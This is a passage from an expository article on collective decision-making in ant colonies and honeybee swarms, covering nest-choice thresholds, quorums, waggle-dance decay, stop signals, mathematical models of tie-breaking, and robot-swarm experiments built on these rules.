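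The experimenters then took data from an earlier experiment, in which they had recorded every visit, and grouped the informed workers by how often they had been to the nest. Those in the top quarter, with at least 37 visits, had an estimated 0.89 probability of carrying nestmates there even when it was empty. For the next quarter, with 17 to 36 visits, the estimate was 0.23. It was zero for the less experienced half and for workers who had never been there. The quorum threshold did not differ detectably between the groups.

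Familiarity with the particular nest is a better explanation for why experienced workers start carrying sooner than a general restlessness that also makes them explore more, because the same workers were no quicker than others to carry to an unfamiliar nest. Their early start gives them more influence than other ants, since they fill the nest that less informed workers later find crowded.

This could split a colony if different scouts knew different nests. In simulations with two identical nests, giving informed ants more independence made colonies more cohesive only when at least seven eighths of those ants knew the same nest. Real colonies may often meet that condition. After a week with two nests of different quality, about 93% of the workers found near the nests were at the same one.

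*The influence of the few* (2018) goes further and describes a stable "oligarchy" of ants that controls the flow of information during a move. The researchers tagged every worker in six colonies of 72 to 113 ants and offered each colony two nests that were better than its current one and identical in quality. The experiment is evidence about which ants steer the colony towards agreement, but it can't show that those ants make the colony more accurate, because the two nests were equally good.

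### Do ants compare nests?

In 2001, Mallon, Pratt and Franks suggested two ways individual judgements could lead a colony to the better nest. Ants might wait longer before recruiting nestmates to a poor nest, so recruitment to better nests would begin sooner. Ants that had seen both nests might also compare them and recruit to the better one.

The evidence seemed to support both ideas. When only one new nest was available, ants in four of six colonies took significantly longer to recruit to a poor nest than to a good one. When three colonies could choose between a good and a poor nest, 79% of the active ants visited both, and 92% of the ants that switched between nests recruited to the good one.

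A radio-tag experiment in 2009 cast doubt on this. Robinson, Smith and colleagues placed a poor nest 30 cm from the old one and a good nest 120 cm away, so the walk to the good nest took about four times as long. Ants that found the good nest first mostly stayed with it, while many that found the poor nest first moved on. Yet the researchers detected no difference between the two nests in how long ants hesitated before recruiting to them.

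Robinson and colleagues argued in 2011 that their fixed-threshold rule, under which ants don't remember the nests they reject, explains all of these results. When only one nest is available, the rule makes an ant appear to hesitate. In their model, an ant accepts a good nest on 76% of visits and a poor one on 24%, so she needs an average of 1/0.76 = 1.3 visits to accept the good nest and 1/0.24 = 4.2 to accept the poor one. An observer would see her take about three times as long to accept the poor nest, although she is only rejecting it and coming back.

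Most of the delay disappears when both nests are available. An ant that keeps rejecting the poor nest tends to find the good one and accept that instead, so the ants that recruit to the poor nest are mainly those that accepted it early. Robinson and colleagues estimated that a searching ant has about a 70% chance of returning to the nest she has just left. If that figure is right and all ants are alike, those that accept the poor nest do so after an average of 2.3 visits from first finding it, compared with 1.3 for the good nest. A difference that small would be hard to detect among the few ants that lead tandem runs.

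The rule can also produce behavior that looks like comparison. In simulations of the 2001 experiment, 85% of active ants visited both nests and 98% of those that switched recruited to the good one, close to the real figures of 79% and 92%. The simulated ants had no memory, so the original figures can't show that real ants used memory to compare nests.

In their experiment with 752 tagged ants and three new nests, one good and two poor, Robinson and colleagues tested directly whether individual ants compare nests. An ant that has visited the good nest and then a poor one should go back to the good nest if she is comparing them. If she has forgotten both, she should be as likely to find the other poor nest as the good one. Only 20 ants visited the good nest and then a poor one before the quorum. Eleven returned to the good nest and nine went on to the other poor one.

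With 20 ants, this test can rule out a strong preference but not a weak one. If each ant had a 75% chance of returning to the good nest, 11 or fewer would return in only 4% of such experiments. If the chance were 60%, this would happen in 40% of them. Robinson and colleagues also found that a model in which each nest shifts an ant's standard for the next one fitted the timing data almost equally well.

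In *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014) also tested whether comparison matters, by preventing it. They fitted each of two new nests with an automatic door that responded to an ant's radio tag. Once an ant had entered one nest, the door of the other stayed shut to her until the colony reached a quorum. The six colonies also went through a control trial in which tagged ants could enter either nest.

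Preventing ants from comparing the nests did no visible harm. The median time before carrying began was 38 minutes in both trials. When the nests were far apart, all three colonies chose the good nest with and without the restriction. When the nests were close together, the colony split between them in most trials, probably because the doors delayed ants in tandem runs and the followers wandered into the neighboring nest. The only colony whose result changed did better with the restriction.

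So colonies can choose well without individual comparisons. But the experiment is weaker evidence of how much comparisons normally help, because it prevented few of them. In the control trials, only 13 of the 115 active ants visited both nests. Masuda and colleagues also point out that six colonies are too few to detect a modest loss of accuracy. In their model, colonies are slower and less accurate when dissatisfied ants are prevented from moving to the good nest, but they still choose correctly about 70% of the time.

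The evidence that workers of the related *Temnothorax rugatulus* can compare nests comes from how long they take to decide. In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (2018), Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik gave whole colonies and isolated workers either one new nest or a choice of two, and measured how long each took to finish moving the brood. Isolated workers took longer with two nests than with one, while colonies took less time (p = 0.04 in each case).

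An ant with no memory should not take longer to decide when she has a choice of nests. With the same acceptance and return chances as before, she would make an average of 2.1 visits before settling if both nests were available, and 2.7 if only one was, averaged over trials with a good nest and trials with a poor one. Real workers did take longer when they had a choice, which suggests that they remembered the nests and compared them. Colonies, meanwhile, behaved as if the two nests were in a race, which ends when the faster one finishes and so cuts off the slowest decisions.

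These results are consistent if ants can compare nests but colonies rarely depend on comparison. An isolated worker has to visit both nests herself, whereas a scout with nestmates usually sees only one before the colony commits. The species may also differ. Robinson, Feinerman and Franks suggest that comparison could matter more when a colony moves without urgency from an intact nest, or that ants might use it to adjust their standards slowly to the nests around them.

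### A ranking that no ant makes

Variation among workers lets a colony distinguish between acceptable nests of different quality. If every ant had the same threshold and judged nests without error, the colony could only sort nests into acceptable and unacceptable, because every ant would accept any nest it visited that was above the threshold, however good the nest was.

Suppose nests have qualities of 4, 5, 6 and 7 on some scale, and workers' thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Of 100 workers who inspect each nest, about 16 accept the first, 50 the second, 84 the third and 98 the fourth. Each worker only accepts or rejects a nest, but more workers accept the better nests. A better nest therefore gains recruiters faster and is more likely to reach its quorum first. Errors of judgement can have a similar effect, because an ant is more likely to overlook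 a small shortfall than a large one.

Masuda and colleagues modeled a simplified colony with two kinds of ant. Undemanding ants accept either of two nests, while choosy ants accept only the good one and leave the poor one after a while. They proved that in a very large colony with equal numbers of scouts starting at each nest, the good nest is always ahead, so it reaches any quorum first. In a colony of 100 ants, the poor nest sometimes reached the quorum first by chance. A larger share of choosy ants made the choice more accurate, and also faster unless those ants stayed too long in the poor nest. Undemanding ants are useful when every nest is poor, because they can still form a quorum and get the colony into shelter.

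It is less certain that real workers have stable thresholds that differ from ant to ant. Robinson, Feinerman and Franks tracked 38 ants that visited nests at least twice in each of their colony's two trials. Six of them switched between nests, or tried to, in both trials, compared with about three expected by chance. An ant's overall activity did not significantly predict whether she switched, so these six may have had higher thresholds. The sample is small, and the experimenters still called the variation in thresholds a hypothesis.

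## How a honeybee swarm chooses a home

A rock ant scout mostly just accepts or rejects a nest, but a honeybee scout also signals how good her site is by dancing longer for a better one. The swarm's choice depends on these differences in dance length.

The swarm has limited time to choose a home, because rain can soak it and it lives on the sugar solution its bees brought from the old hive. Seeley and Visscher (2003) report in *Choosing a home* that each bee carries 30 to 40 milligrams, so a swarm of 10,000 sets out with only 300 to 400 grams. Meanwhile, several hundred of its oldest bees search about 30 square miles of countryside, according to Thomas Seeley's article *Honeybee House Hunting* in Northern Woodlands. If the swarm is at the centre of that area, its scouts fly up to five kilometres away.

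### What makes a good cavity

Honeybees prefer a cavity of more than 20 litres with an entrance smaller than 30 square centimetres. They also prefer the entrance to face south, several metres above the ground and at the bottom of the cavity. Most of these preferences help the colony survive winter, when it stays active inside its nest instead of going dormant. The bees press together and shiver to keep the centre of the cluster at about 35 °C, and they need 18 to 27 kilograms of honey as fuel. A colony in a small cavity can't store that much, and one in a draughty cavity loses heat too fast. In either case, the colony dies before spring.

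A scout who finds a cavity spends about half an hour inspecting it. She goes inside 10 to 30 times, for about a minute each time, and looks over the outside between visits. By the end she has walked 60 metres or more and covered all the inner surfaces.

To test whether bees choose by volume, Seeley (1977) offered swarms cubical boxes of various sizes. When he reversed the volumes of a 5-litre and a 25-litre box, the swarm still chose the larger one, so it had not just preferred one location. Martin Lindauer had made a similar swap with two hives of equal size, one sheltered by brush. The sheltered hive attracted 20 to 30 scouts and lively dances, while the exposed one attracted only three scouts and sluggish dances. When he moved the brush to the other hive, the scouts there began to dance vigorously and those from the first hive stopped.

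### How dances differ

Each circuit of a waggle dance consists of a waggle run, in which the bee moves forward while shaking her body, and a return to her starting point. Seeley and Buhrman filmed dances for two nest boxes on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine. The island has few trees and therefore few natural cavities to distract the scouts. The boxes had identical small entrances, but one held 40 litres and the other 15. Halfway through, the experimenters swapped the volumes, so location could not explain any difference in the dances.

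In two filmed swarms, dances for the 40-litre box averaged 37.5 and 34.8 waggle runs, compared with 14.2 and 13.3 for the 15-litre box. Scouts from the larger box danced for about twice as long and made more runs per second. Lively dancers took about 1.2 seconds to circle back after each run, while sluggish ones took more than 2 seconds. The waggle run itself lasted about 0.6 seconds in both.

A single dance is a poor guide to a site's quality. In the first swarm, the number of waggle runs per dance for the better, 40-litre box had a standard deviation of 27.7, so many of those dances must have been no longer than a typical dance for the mediocre box. The difference is much clearer across the whole swarm, partly because the better box also had more dancers. The first swarm performed 43 dances for the better box, with about 1,610 waggle runs in total, and 13 dances for the mediocre box, with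 about 185. In the second swarm, the totals were about 1,290 and 200 runs.

Bees without a site of their own follow these dances and fly out to look. They seem to pick a dancer at random, so a site with nine times as many waggle runs should get roughly nine times as many visitors. Each recruit inspects the cavity herself and dances only if she also rates it highly enough, which keeps one scout's mistake from spreading.

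### Why shorter dances help the better site

A scout returns to her site several times and usually dances after each visit, but each dance is about 15 circuits shorter than the one before. The American Scientist article by Seeley, Visscher and Passino works out the effect for two scouts whose first dances have 90 and 30 circuits. The scout from the better site performs

90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits,

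and the other performs

30 + 15 = 45 circuits.

The first dances differ by a factor of three, but the totals differ by a factor of seven, because the scout from the better site dances both longer and more often. In general, a scout who starts with a circuits and drops d each time performs a total of

a(a + d)/(2d)

circuits, if a is a multiple of d. The article describes the growth of this advantage as nearly exponential, but the formula shows that the total grows roughly with the square of the first dance. A modest difference therefore becomes only moderately larger. First dances of 90 and 75 circuits, a ratio of 1.2, give totals of 315 and 225, a ratio of 1.4. Recruitment then enlarges the difference further, because the recruits dance too.

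The decay also stops a mediocre site from building a large lead. Suppose a site gains one new dancer for every 45 circuits danced for it, each scout dances every half hour, and plenty of scouts are still uncommitted. A scout at the mediocre site performs a total of 45 circuits, so she only replaces herself. If scouts find this site at hour 0, it will still have only one or two active dancers at hour 4. If they then find the excellent site, each of its dancers will recruit seven more, and by hour 6 the excellent site will have about 70 active dancers.

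If dances never got shorter, the mediocre site would win. Each of its dancers would keep performing 30 circuits every half hour, so their number would grow by two thirds each half hour. It would reach about 60 by hour 4 and 165, roughly the swarm's quorum, by hour 5. The excellent site would have only nine dancers by then, even though its dances were three times as long.

A swarm reaches agreement mainly by recruiting uncommitted scouts to the winning site, rather than by converting scouts who supported other sites. When a scout finishes dancing for a site, about 80% of the time she stops dancing altogether. Support for the other sites shrinks because the scouts who stop are not replaced.

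There are only so many uncommitted scouts, so growth at one site limits growth at the others. In the invented example, suppose scarcity doubles the number of circuits needed to win a new dancer, from 45 to 90. Each dancer for the mediocre site then recruits only half a replacement on average, while each dancer for the excellent site still recruits 3.5. Seeley and Buhrman saw the reverse when they made a 40-litre box less attractive by enlarging its entrance. Dancing for it died down, the number of scouts at the 15-litre box rose sharply, and one swarm took off towards the smaller box within an hour.

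Robots can also reach agreement with rules like these. March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023), in *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*, programmed up to 35 small robots with rules based on a model of house-hunting bees by List et al. (2009). Each robot advertised an option for a time that depended on the option's quality, then became undecided again. Undecided robots could discover an option independently or copy a neighbour. The robots reached consensus without central control. Each could receive messages only from within seven centimetres, so the strength of the consensus depended on how crowded the robots were and how they moved. The model leaves out the gradual shortening of the bees' dances, so the experiment is better evidence for the general method than for the bees' version of it.

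### Five boxes on Appledore Island

In Seeley and Buhrman's five-box experiment, four out of five swarms chose the excellent box. This was a valid test of choice only if the bees would also have accepted the mediocre boxes. The experimenters first tried to make a mediocre box by enlarging the entrance, but scouts abandoned it, so they reduced the volume instead. Three swarms preferred a 40-litre box to a 15-litre one, but each took the 15-litre box after the experimenters spoiled the larger one. The five-box trials therefore used one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes, all with the same small entrance. The excellent box stood in a different place in each trial, and the people counting scouts did not know which one it was.

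In the four successful trials, scouts found at least one mediocre box before the excellent one. In two of them, scouts found the excellent box about four hours later, and in another, many bees were already visiting a mediocre box when scouts found the excellent one. Support for the mediocre boxes grew slowly enough for the excellent one to catch up, as expected if dance length depends on quality and each scout eventually stops dancing.

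The swarm that chose wrongly took a mediocre box that its scouts had found first. The head start is probably not the reason, because at the end of the first day that box had fewer visitors than another mediocre one. On the second day, bees hardly danced for any site except the chosen box, even the excellent one, and Seeley and Buhrman could not explain why.

A good site can't gain support unless scouts dance for it. In Seeley and Visscher's later experiment, a scout inspected a suitable box excitedly for 62 minutes but did not dance for it that day, perhaps because she had found it late in the afternoon. A swarm may be most likely to overlook a good site soon after finding it, when few bees know about it and the behaviour of one or two can matter a great deal.

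### A quorum at the site, not agreement among the dancers

Dancing usually narrows to one site before a swarm leaves, so researchers long suspected that scouts wait until all the dancers agree. In one swarm of about 4,000 bees in July 1997, scouts danced for 11 sites over three days. No site stood out during the first half of the roughly 16 hours of dancing, but one gradually gained support, and in the last few hours every dance was for that site. But nobody had seen scouts go around the cluster to check what the others were dancing for.

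Seeley and Visscher tested whether scouts wait for agreement or for a quorum by offering each of four swarms two identical boxes, 250 metres from the swarm in different directions. Each box was attached to a dark hut and had a glass wall, so an observer could count the scouts inside and outside. A camera recorded the dances, and microphones in the cluster picked up piping, a high-pitched vibration that scouts produce to prepare the swarm for flight. Piping should begin when the dancing becomes unanimous if scouts wait for agreement, or when enough bees are at one box if they wait for a quorum.

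Piping started ten times in the four swarms, and each time at least 10 bees were at one of the boxes. Three of those times, the dancers were still divided. In another swarm, nearly all the dances were for one box from the start, but piping began only after almost an hour, when about 20 bees were at the box. It stopped when the number fell, resumed at about 25, stopped again at about 10, and resumed at about 20. So agreement among the dancers was neither necessary nor sufficient for piping.

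These records show only that piping and crowding occur together. To test whether crowding causes piping, the researchers placed five identical good boxes close together, which spread the scouts out so that fewer were in each. In a second trial, each swarm had only one box. All four swarms took longer to leave when there were five boxes, an average of 442 minutes compared with 196 for one box.

Only four swarms were tested, and there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four would be slower with five boxes even if the number of boxes had no effect. But the average delay was more than four hours, and the records from one swarm fit the explanation closely. In that swarm, with five boxes, the number of scouts at any one box never rose above 10, and strong piping began after 244 minutes of dancing instead of 79. The trials are also further evidence that swarms do not wait for agreement among the dancers.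 The five boxes stood so close together that dances for any of them would have indicated practically the same place, but this apparent agreement did not make the swarms leave.

It is not clear how a scout senses the quorum. There may be just enough light near the entrance for her to see other bees moving. Scouts at a popular site also bump into one another often, so a bee might judge their number by the rate of contact, much as a rock ant seems to.

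If a swarm waited for full agreement, scouts would have to keep sampling the dances across the cluster, and a single bee that kept dancing for a poor site could delay thousands of others. A quorum avoids both problems but still requires many bees to have visited the site. Seeley and Visscher suggest that natural selection has adjusted the quorum's size to balance speed against accuracy.

### Piping, warm-up and take-off

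Most bees in the cluster have never seen the new site and are too cool to fly. According to *Moving without a purpose*, a study of how swarms find their way, a scout that has sensed a quorum begins piping when she next returns to the swarm. To pipe, she scrambles through the cluster, stopping every second or so to press her thorax against another bee and vibrate her flight muscles. Each pulse lasts about 0.8 seconds at roughly 200 hertz. The other bees respond by shivering until their flight muscles reach about 35 °C, which usually takes the swarm an hour or more.

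During the hour-long warm-up, scouts from the chosen site keep recruiting while support for the other sites continues to fade. Most swarms therefore leave with nearly all the dancers in agreement, even though agreement did not start the preparations.

Scouts can still call off the move. One of Seeley and Visscher's swarms stopped piping when storm clouds darkened the sky, although many scouts were still at the box. Piping resumed when the sky brightened and stopped again when the clouds returned, and the swarm stayed where it was overnight. Early on, a drop in the number of scouts at the box also stopped the piping. Just before take-off, however, that number usually fell sharply, presumably because the scouts had gone back to join the swarm, and the swarm left anyway.

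About ten minutes before take-off, the bees that have been piping begin a second signal, the buzz-run, according to Rittschof and Seeley (2008). A scout zigzags through the cluster, buzzing her wings and butting into other bees. Rangel et al. (2010) describe the buzz-run as the signal that releases the swarm into the air once every bee is warm enough. A bee in the cluster doesn't need to know anything about the site. She only has to warm up when a scout pipes at her and fly when the buzz-runners break up the cluster.

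Once the swarm is in the air, the scouts that know the way have to guide the rest. If about 150 bees have visited the site when the quorum forms, they make up only 1.5% of a swarm of 10,000. The scouts fly fast through the top of the swarm towards the new home, drift back along the swarm's edge and then fly forward again. The other bees align themselves with the scouts. On arrival, the scouts settle at the entrance and mark it with a scent they release.

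### Split decisions and failed departures

A swarm can take off while its scouts are still divided, because a quorum at one site does not prevent another site from having many supporters. Lindauer saw this in 2 of the 19 swarms he studied, and Seeley and Visscher saw it in one of their four. All three swarms split in the air, stalled and settled again. Two later reached agreement and moved successfully. The third, one of Lindauer's, lost its queen in the split, so its move failed.

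Seeley and Visscher released the queen of a swarm that had plenty of scouts at both boxes, to see whether the swarm could move. In the 20 minutes before take-off, scouts performed 2,824 waggle runs (89%) for one box and 360 for the other. Even with this majority, the swarm failed to move to the favoured box. The bees formed an unusually large cloud on both sides of a building, and the larger part moved about 40 metres towards the box before it stopped. Only about ten bees reached the box, and half the swarm was back on its mount within 11 minutes of take-off.

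The scouts then resumed dancing, and this time many more of them visited the favoured box than the other. The swarm took off again an hour and nine minutes after its first attempt and reached its new home. Because the first departure failed, the bees had to use energy warming up and flying twice.

Of the five take-offs recorded in *Choosing a home*, only this one was strongly split. In two others the scouts did not fully agree, but most of the dancing favoured the chosen box. The *American Scientist* article makes strong splits seem common in these trials, because it describes swarms as routinely leaving while scouts danced strongly for both boxes.

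A swarm is more likely to split between two identical boxes than when one site is clearly better. Scouts at two equally good sites should start with dances of about the same length and shorten them at the same rate, so dance length alone gives neither site an advantage. Chance can still put one site ahead, and scouts can help by interrupting dances for the other with stop signals, which are short buzzes usually given with a head butt.

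## How stop signals let a swarm break a tie

In 2012 Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and four colleagues identified the dancers that scouts interrupt with stop signals. They then used a model to work out how this helps a swarm choose between two equally good sites.

### Which dancers the scouts interrupt

The researchers first filmed 40 dancing scouts on two swarms. Of these, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals from 40 different bees. A signaller typically followed the dancer for about three circuits, then lunged at her, pressed her head against the dancer and buzzed for about a fifth of a second. The dancer rarely stopped at once, but usually did within a minute of the first signal. Stop signals also have a cumulative effect on foragers, according to *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*.

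In 109 dances on three more swarms, stop signals were concentrated near the end of the dance. Long dances collected few signals midway through, whereas they would have collected many if dancers had simply become more likely over time both to stop and to receive signals. The timing is good evidence that stop signals end dances. However, the researchers did not deliver any signals themselves, so they cannot rule out that bees also target dancers that are already tiring.

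In the main experiment, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest cavities and offered each two identical nest boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow, then followed dancers with a microphone and noted which scouts gave them stop signals. Before either swarm had chosen, dancers received 213 stop signals from supporters of the rival box and only 24 from supporters of their own. Because a few very active bees could have produced this difference, the researchers also counted the signallers. At least 46 bees signalled rivals and at least 14 signalled their own side, still far from the split that indiscriminate signalling would produce.

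Scouts stopped targeting dancers for the other box once piping began, which showed that one box had reached its quorum. Dancers then received 185 signals from supporters of the other box and 210 from supporters of their own, about the split expected from the numbers of marked scouts. Stopping all the dances probably helps to gather the scouts at the cluster, where the swarm needs them for take-off.

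Two other swarms had only one box to consider. Before the quorum, 26% of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes. After the quorum, the figures were 86% with one box and 77% with two. This fits the idea that bees direct early stop signals mainly at dancers for a rival site. But dancers in the same swarm are not independent, and there were only two swarms of each kind, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value (below 0.0001) suggests.

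It is not clear how a scout recognises a rival. She may read the direction in the dance or smell the site on the dancer. The researchers thought she probably did not use the paint, because scouts in the unpainted swarms gave stop signals too, but those signals may not have been aimed at rivals.

The claim that stop signals break ties rests on the model. The experiment could not show that a swarm without stop signals would stall, because all of these swarms had them. The signals also do not always prevent a split. Seeley and Visscher's earlier swarm presumably used them too, but it took off while its scouts were divided between two identical boxes.

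### The strength needed to break a tie

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013) analysed the model further in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*. Let a and b be the shares of scouts committed to sites A and B, and let u = 1 − a − b be the uncommitted share. If both sites have value v, then

da/dt = vu + vua − a/v − sab

db/dt = vu + vub − b/v − sab.

The first term represents uncommitted scouts that discover the site themselves, and the second represents those that its supporters recruit. Discovery and recruitment are both faster at better sites. Supporters abandon the site at a rate of 1/v, so they keep supporting a good site for longer. In the last term, stop signals of strength s from the rival group send supporters back to the uncommitted pool.

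Subtracting the second equation from the first shows how A's lead changes:

d(a − b)/dt = (vu − 1/v)(a − b).

Stop signals don't directly change A's lead, because both groups lose supporters to them at the same rate. The lead grows if u is greater than 1/v² and shrinks if u is smaller. Stop signals affect the outcome only by keeping more scouts uncommitted, which gives the larger group more bees to recruit.

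To find the critical strength, suppose that each site has a share x of the scouts and that the numbers have settled, so that

vu + vux − x/v − sx² = 0.

At the tipping point u = 1/v². The first term is then 1/v and the next two cancel, leaving sx² = 1/v. Since x = (1 − u)/2 = (v² − 1)/(2v²), the critical strength is

s = 4v³/(v² − 1)².

This holds for v above 1. At lower values, u would have to be at least 1 for a lead to grow, so no amount of signalling could break the tie.

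Suppose the stop signals have a strength of 2. Breaking a tie between two sites of value 2 requires a strength of 32/9, or about 3.56, so the swarm stays deadlocked, with about 41% of scouts committed to each site and 19% uncommitted. A lead would grow only if more than 25% were uncommitted, so any chance lead shrinks. Breaking a tie between two sites of value 3 requires a strength of only 108/64, or about 1.69. An even split would leave 12.3% of scouts uncommitted, just over the 11.1% needed for a lead to grow, so the first chance lead grows and the swarm picks one of the sites at random.

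Breaking the tie doesn't guarantee a clear majority. In the second case, 62% of scouts end up at one site and 27% at the other. If the quorum were 70%, the swarm would still be undecided. Doubling the strength to 4 changes the split to 78% and 11%.

In the model, stop signals break a tie only if scouts direct them at dancers for rival sites. If scouts signalled all dancers alike, every dancer would face the same risk of interruption, so the larger group would lose more bees and its lead would shrink. In the 2012 analysis, a choice between two equal sites then always ended in deadlock. Deadlock also resulted when scouts converted rivals directly to their own site, if they also abandoned sites at even a tiny rate.

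### Waiting over two poor sites

Deadlock can be useful when both sites are poor, because it gives the scouts time to find a better one. In the model, breaking a tie between two poor sites takes stronger stop signals than breaking a tie between two good ones. A swarm with a fixed signal strength can therefore settle quickly on one of two good sites but stay undecided between two poor ones. Pais and colleagues call this value sensitivity. In one of their simulations, the swarm remained tied between two poor sites until a third, better one appeared, then chose it.

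A swarm has limited food, so it can't wait forever for a better site. If none has turned up after a long search, there probably isn't one nearby. Pais and colleagues showed that gradually increasing stop signalling would end the wait. For two sites of value 2, the tie breaks when the signalling strength passes 3.56. At a strength of 4, 50% of the swarm is committed to one site and 25% to the other. At 8, the split is about 65% to 10%, so signalling may have to rise well past the critical point before either site reaches a quorum.

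Bees could break a tie without knowing that the swarm was tied if each signalled more as time passed. In *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017) described a related scheme for artificial networks, in which each agent observes only its neighbours and gradually gives more weight to their opinions. They proved that the group ends up unanimous. This shows that local rules can end a deadlock, but not that bees use such a rule.

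We also don't know whether a real swarm would wait. Waiting works only if the quorum is larger than each site's share of the scouts in the deadlock. When two sites of value 2 are deadlocked, each has 41% of the scouts. In a swarm with 400 scouts, that is about 160 supporters per site, close to the 150 or so visitors at which real swarms started preparing for flight. Such a swarm might reach a quorum at both sites and take off divided. Nobody has matched the model's values to real cavities, so we can't use it to predict whether two 15-litre boxes would be poor enough to make a swarm wait.

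Pais and colleagues cite Seeley and Buhrman's five-box trials as support. They argue that a swarm presumably had to stay deadlocked over the mediocre boxes until its scouts found the excellent one. But the gradual shortening of dances could also explain those results.

### The smallest difference that counts

The swarm can still choose the worse site when two sites differ in value. If the difference is large enough, the model has only one stable outcome, in which the better site leads. If the difference is smaller and the stop signals are strong, there is a second stable outcome in which the worse site leads, and chance events early in the decision can take the swarm there.

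Pais and colleagues calculated how much two sites must differ in value before the worse one can no longer win. This minimum difference grows roughly in proportion to the sites' average value. Similarly, people need a larger difference to tell two heavy weights apart than two light ones, a relation psychologists call Weber's law. Stronger stop signals help a swarm decide between similar sites, but they also increase the minimum difference, so beyond a certain strength the worse site can win.

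A swarm may be able to act on smaller differences than this. In *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018) simulated swarms of 500 bees and found that the swarms could reliably choose the better site even when the worse one was also a stable outcome. Larger swarms did better because chance had less influence. According to the curve fitted to their results, a swarm of 100 bees needs a difference more than two and a half times as large as a swarm of 500 does.

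These predictions still need testing in bees, according to the 2018 paper. It mentions one test for Weber's law in whole colonies, an experiment on rock ants that did not detect it. Rock ants recruit differently from bees and can reunite after a split, so the result does not settle the question for bees.

Pais and colleagues also found evidence that the model does not decide as fast as possible for its error rate, the standard set by the drift-diffusion model. In some simulations, stronger stop signals made the wrong site a second stable outcome, yet decisions became faster without becoming less accurate, so the swarm with weaker signals could not have been optimal. These simulations were preliminary and used particular settings, so other settings might do better. The 2018 paper nevertheless cites this work among analyses that proved the model optimal or nearly so, which overstates what Pais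 and colleagues found.

### Three or more sites

Real swarms usually consider many sites, and the two-site result does not carry over directly. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2017) proved in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* that, with the same settings, no strength of stop signalling can break a tie between three equal sites. The reason is that the third group interrupts dancers for both of the others. If c is its share of the scouts, A's lead over B changes at the rate

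d(a − b)/dt = (vu − 1/v − sc)(a − b).

The new term, −sc, appears because the larger of the two groups loses more bees to the third group's signals. Stronger signals still increase u, but they also increase this loss, which always outweighs the gain. A swarm with these settings would never choose among three equal sites, however good they were.

Reina and colleagues solved this by letting scouts spend more of their effort on signalling. In their model, discovery and abandonment share one strength, and recruitment and stop signals share another. The ratio of the signalling strength to the other, r, measures how much the bees respond to one another compared with acting alone. Stop signals also get stronger as the value of the signaller's site increases, whereas in Pais and colleagues' model they didn't depend on value. The 2012 experiment can't show which assumption is right, because its two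 boxes were identical.

With three or more equal sites, there are two thresholds for r. Below the lower one, the tie always holds. Above the upper one, it always breaks. Between them, the swarm stays tied unless chance gives one site a large enough lead. For sites of value 5, the formulas of Reina and colleagues give these thresholds:

| Number of equal sites | Tie always holds below | Tie always breaks above |
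|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 4.19 |
| 4 | 2.93 | 12.16 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 24.15 |

The upper threshold grows roughly with the square of the number of sites, so a swarm would need a lot of signalling to break a tie among many equal sites. Heavy signalling is a disadvantage when one site is better than the rest, because high r lets an early lead decide the outcome. For example, with one site of value 5 and two of value 4.5, the best site is the only stable outcome when r is below about 2.1, but fewer than half the scouts then commit to it. At higher r, a swarm that starts with all its scouts uncommitted may settle on one of the worse sites.

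Reina and colleagues suggest starting with little signalling and increasing it slowly. The best site would gain a small lead while that was still the only stable outcome, and the extra signalling would then increase the lead until the swarm reached a decision. They cite field observations that recruitment falls over time when the choice is easy and rises overall when it is hard, as with five equally good boxes. These observations are consistent with their suggestion, but r also depends on how often scouts act alone, so a rise in recruitment does not show that r rises.

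In the 2018 simulations, the time to choose the best site grew exponentially with the number of sites, but more signalling shortened it. Natural swarms may rarely face the hardest version of the problem, because a swarm is unlikely to have several excellent cavities of nearly equal quality within reach.

### Weak signals, group recruitment and robots

In all these models, the effect of stop signals rises in proportion to the number of scouts supporting the rival site. But a dancing bee seems to tolerate a few signals before she stops. *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* (March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel, 2024) models swarms in which the signals had little effect until about 30% of scouts supported the rival site. With two sites of quality 9 and 10, these swarms decided faster and left fewer bees at the losing site, but they chose the better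 site less often, because the first site to reach that level of support could suppress the other even when the other was better.

March-Pons and colleagues combined the three measures by multiplying the share of scouts at the better site by the probability of choosing it, then dividing by the decision time. The non-linear response scored higher at nearly all the settings they tried. However, halving the decision time raises this score as much as doubling the chance of choosing the better site. That weighting might suit a choice between two nearly equal cavities, but not between a safe home and one too small to survive in.

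A group could also break a tie without stop signals. In the model in *Symmetry breaking in collective decision-making through higher-order interactions* (March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel, 2025), agents never inhibit one another, but two supporters of the same option can together recruit an undecided agent. Recruitment by pairs increases with the square of an option's support, so a small lead can grow if this effect is strong enough. If only single supporters recruited, the group could stay deadlocked. Bees seem to follow one dancer at a time, so swarms probably don't break ties this way, but the model shows that a swarm's ability to break ties is not in itself evidence for stop signals.

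In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) tested the rule on physical robots. They compared robots that became undecided when they received a conflicting opinion with robots that adopted it immediately, using models, simulations and 24 experiments with 50 small robots. Some updates came from the robots' own observations instead of from other robots, much as scouts discover sites for themselves. When one option was 92% as good as the other, the robots that switched directly formed a stable majority only if at most about 5% of updates came from their own observations. The robots that first became undecided still formed clear majorities when this share was about 17%, or 40% if their own observations also made them undecided first.

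The swarm was again less accurate, because the robots that became undecided first sometimes agreed on the worse option. In simulations, this happened less often in a swarm of 200 than in one of 50. Less independent observation was enough to deadlock the robots when they had five options instead of two.

Zakir and colleagues suggest that honeybees may have evolved the stop signal to keep swarms from splitting. They point out that ants lack such a signal, possibly because a divided ant colony can reunite days after it has moved.

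## How a honeybee colony divides foragers among flower patches

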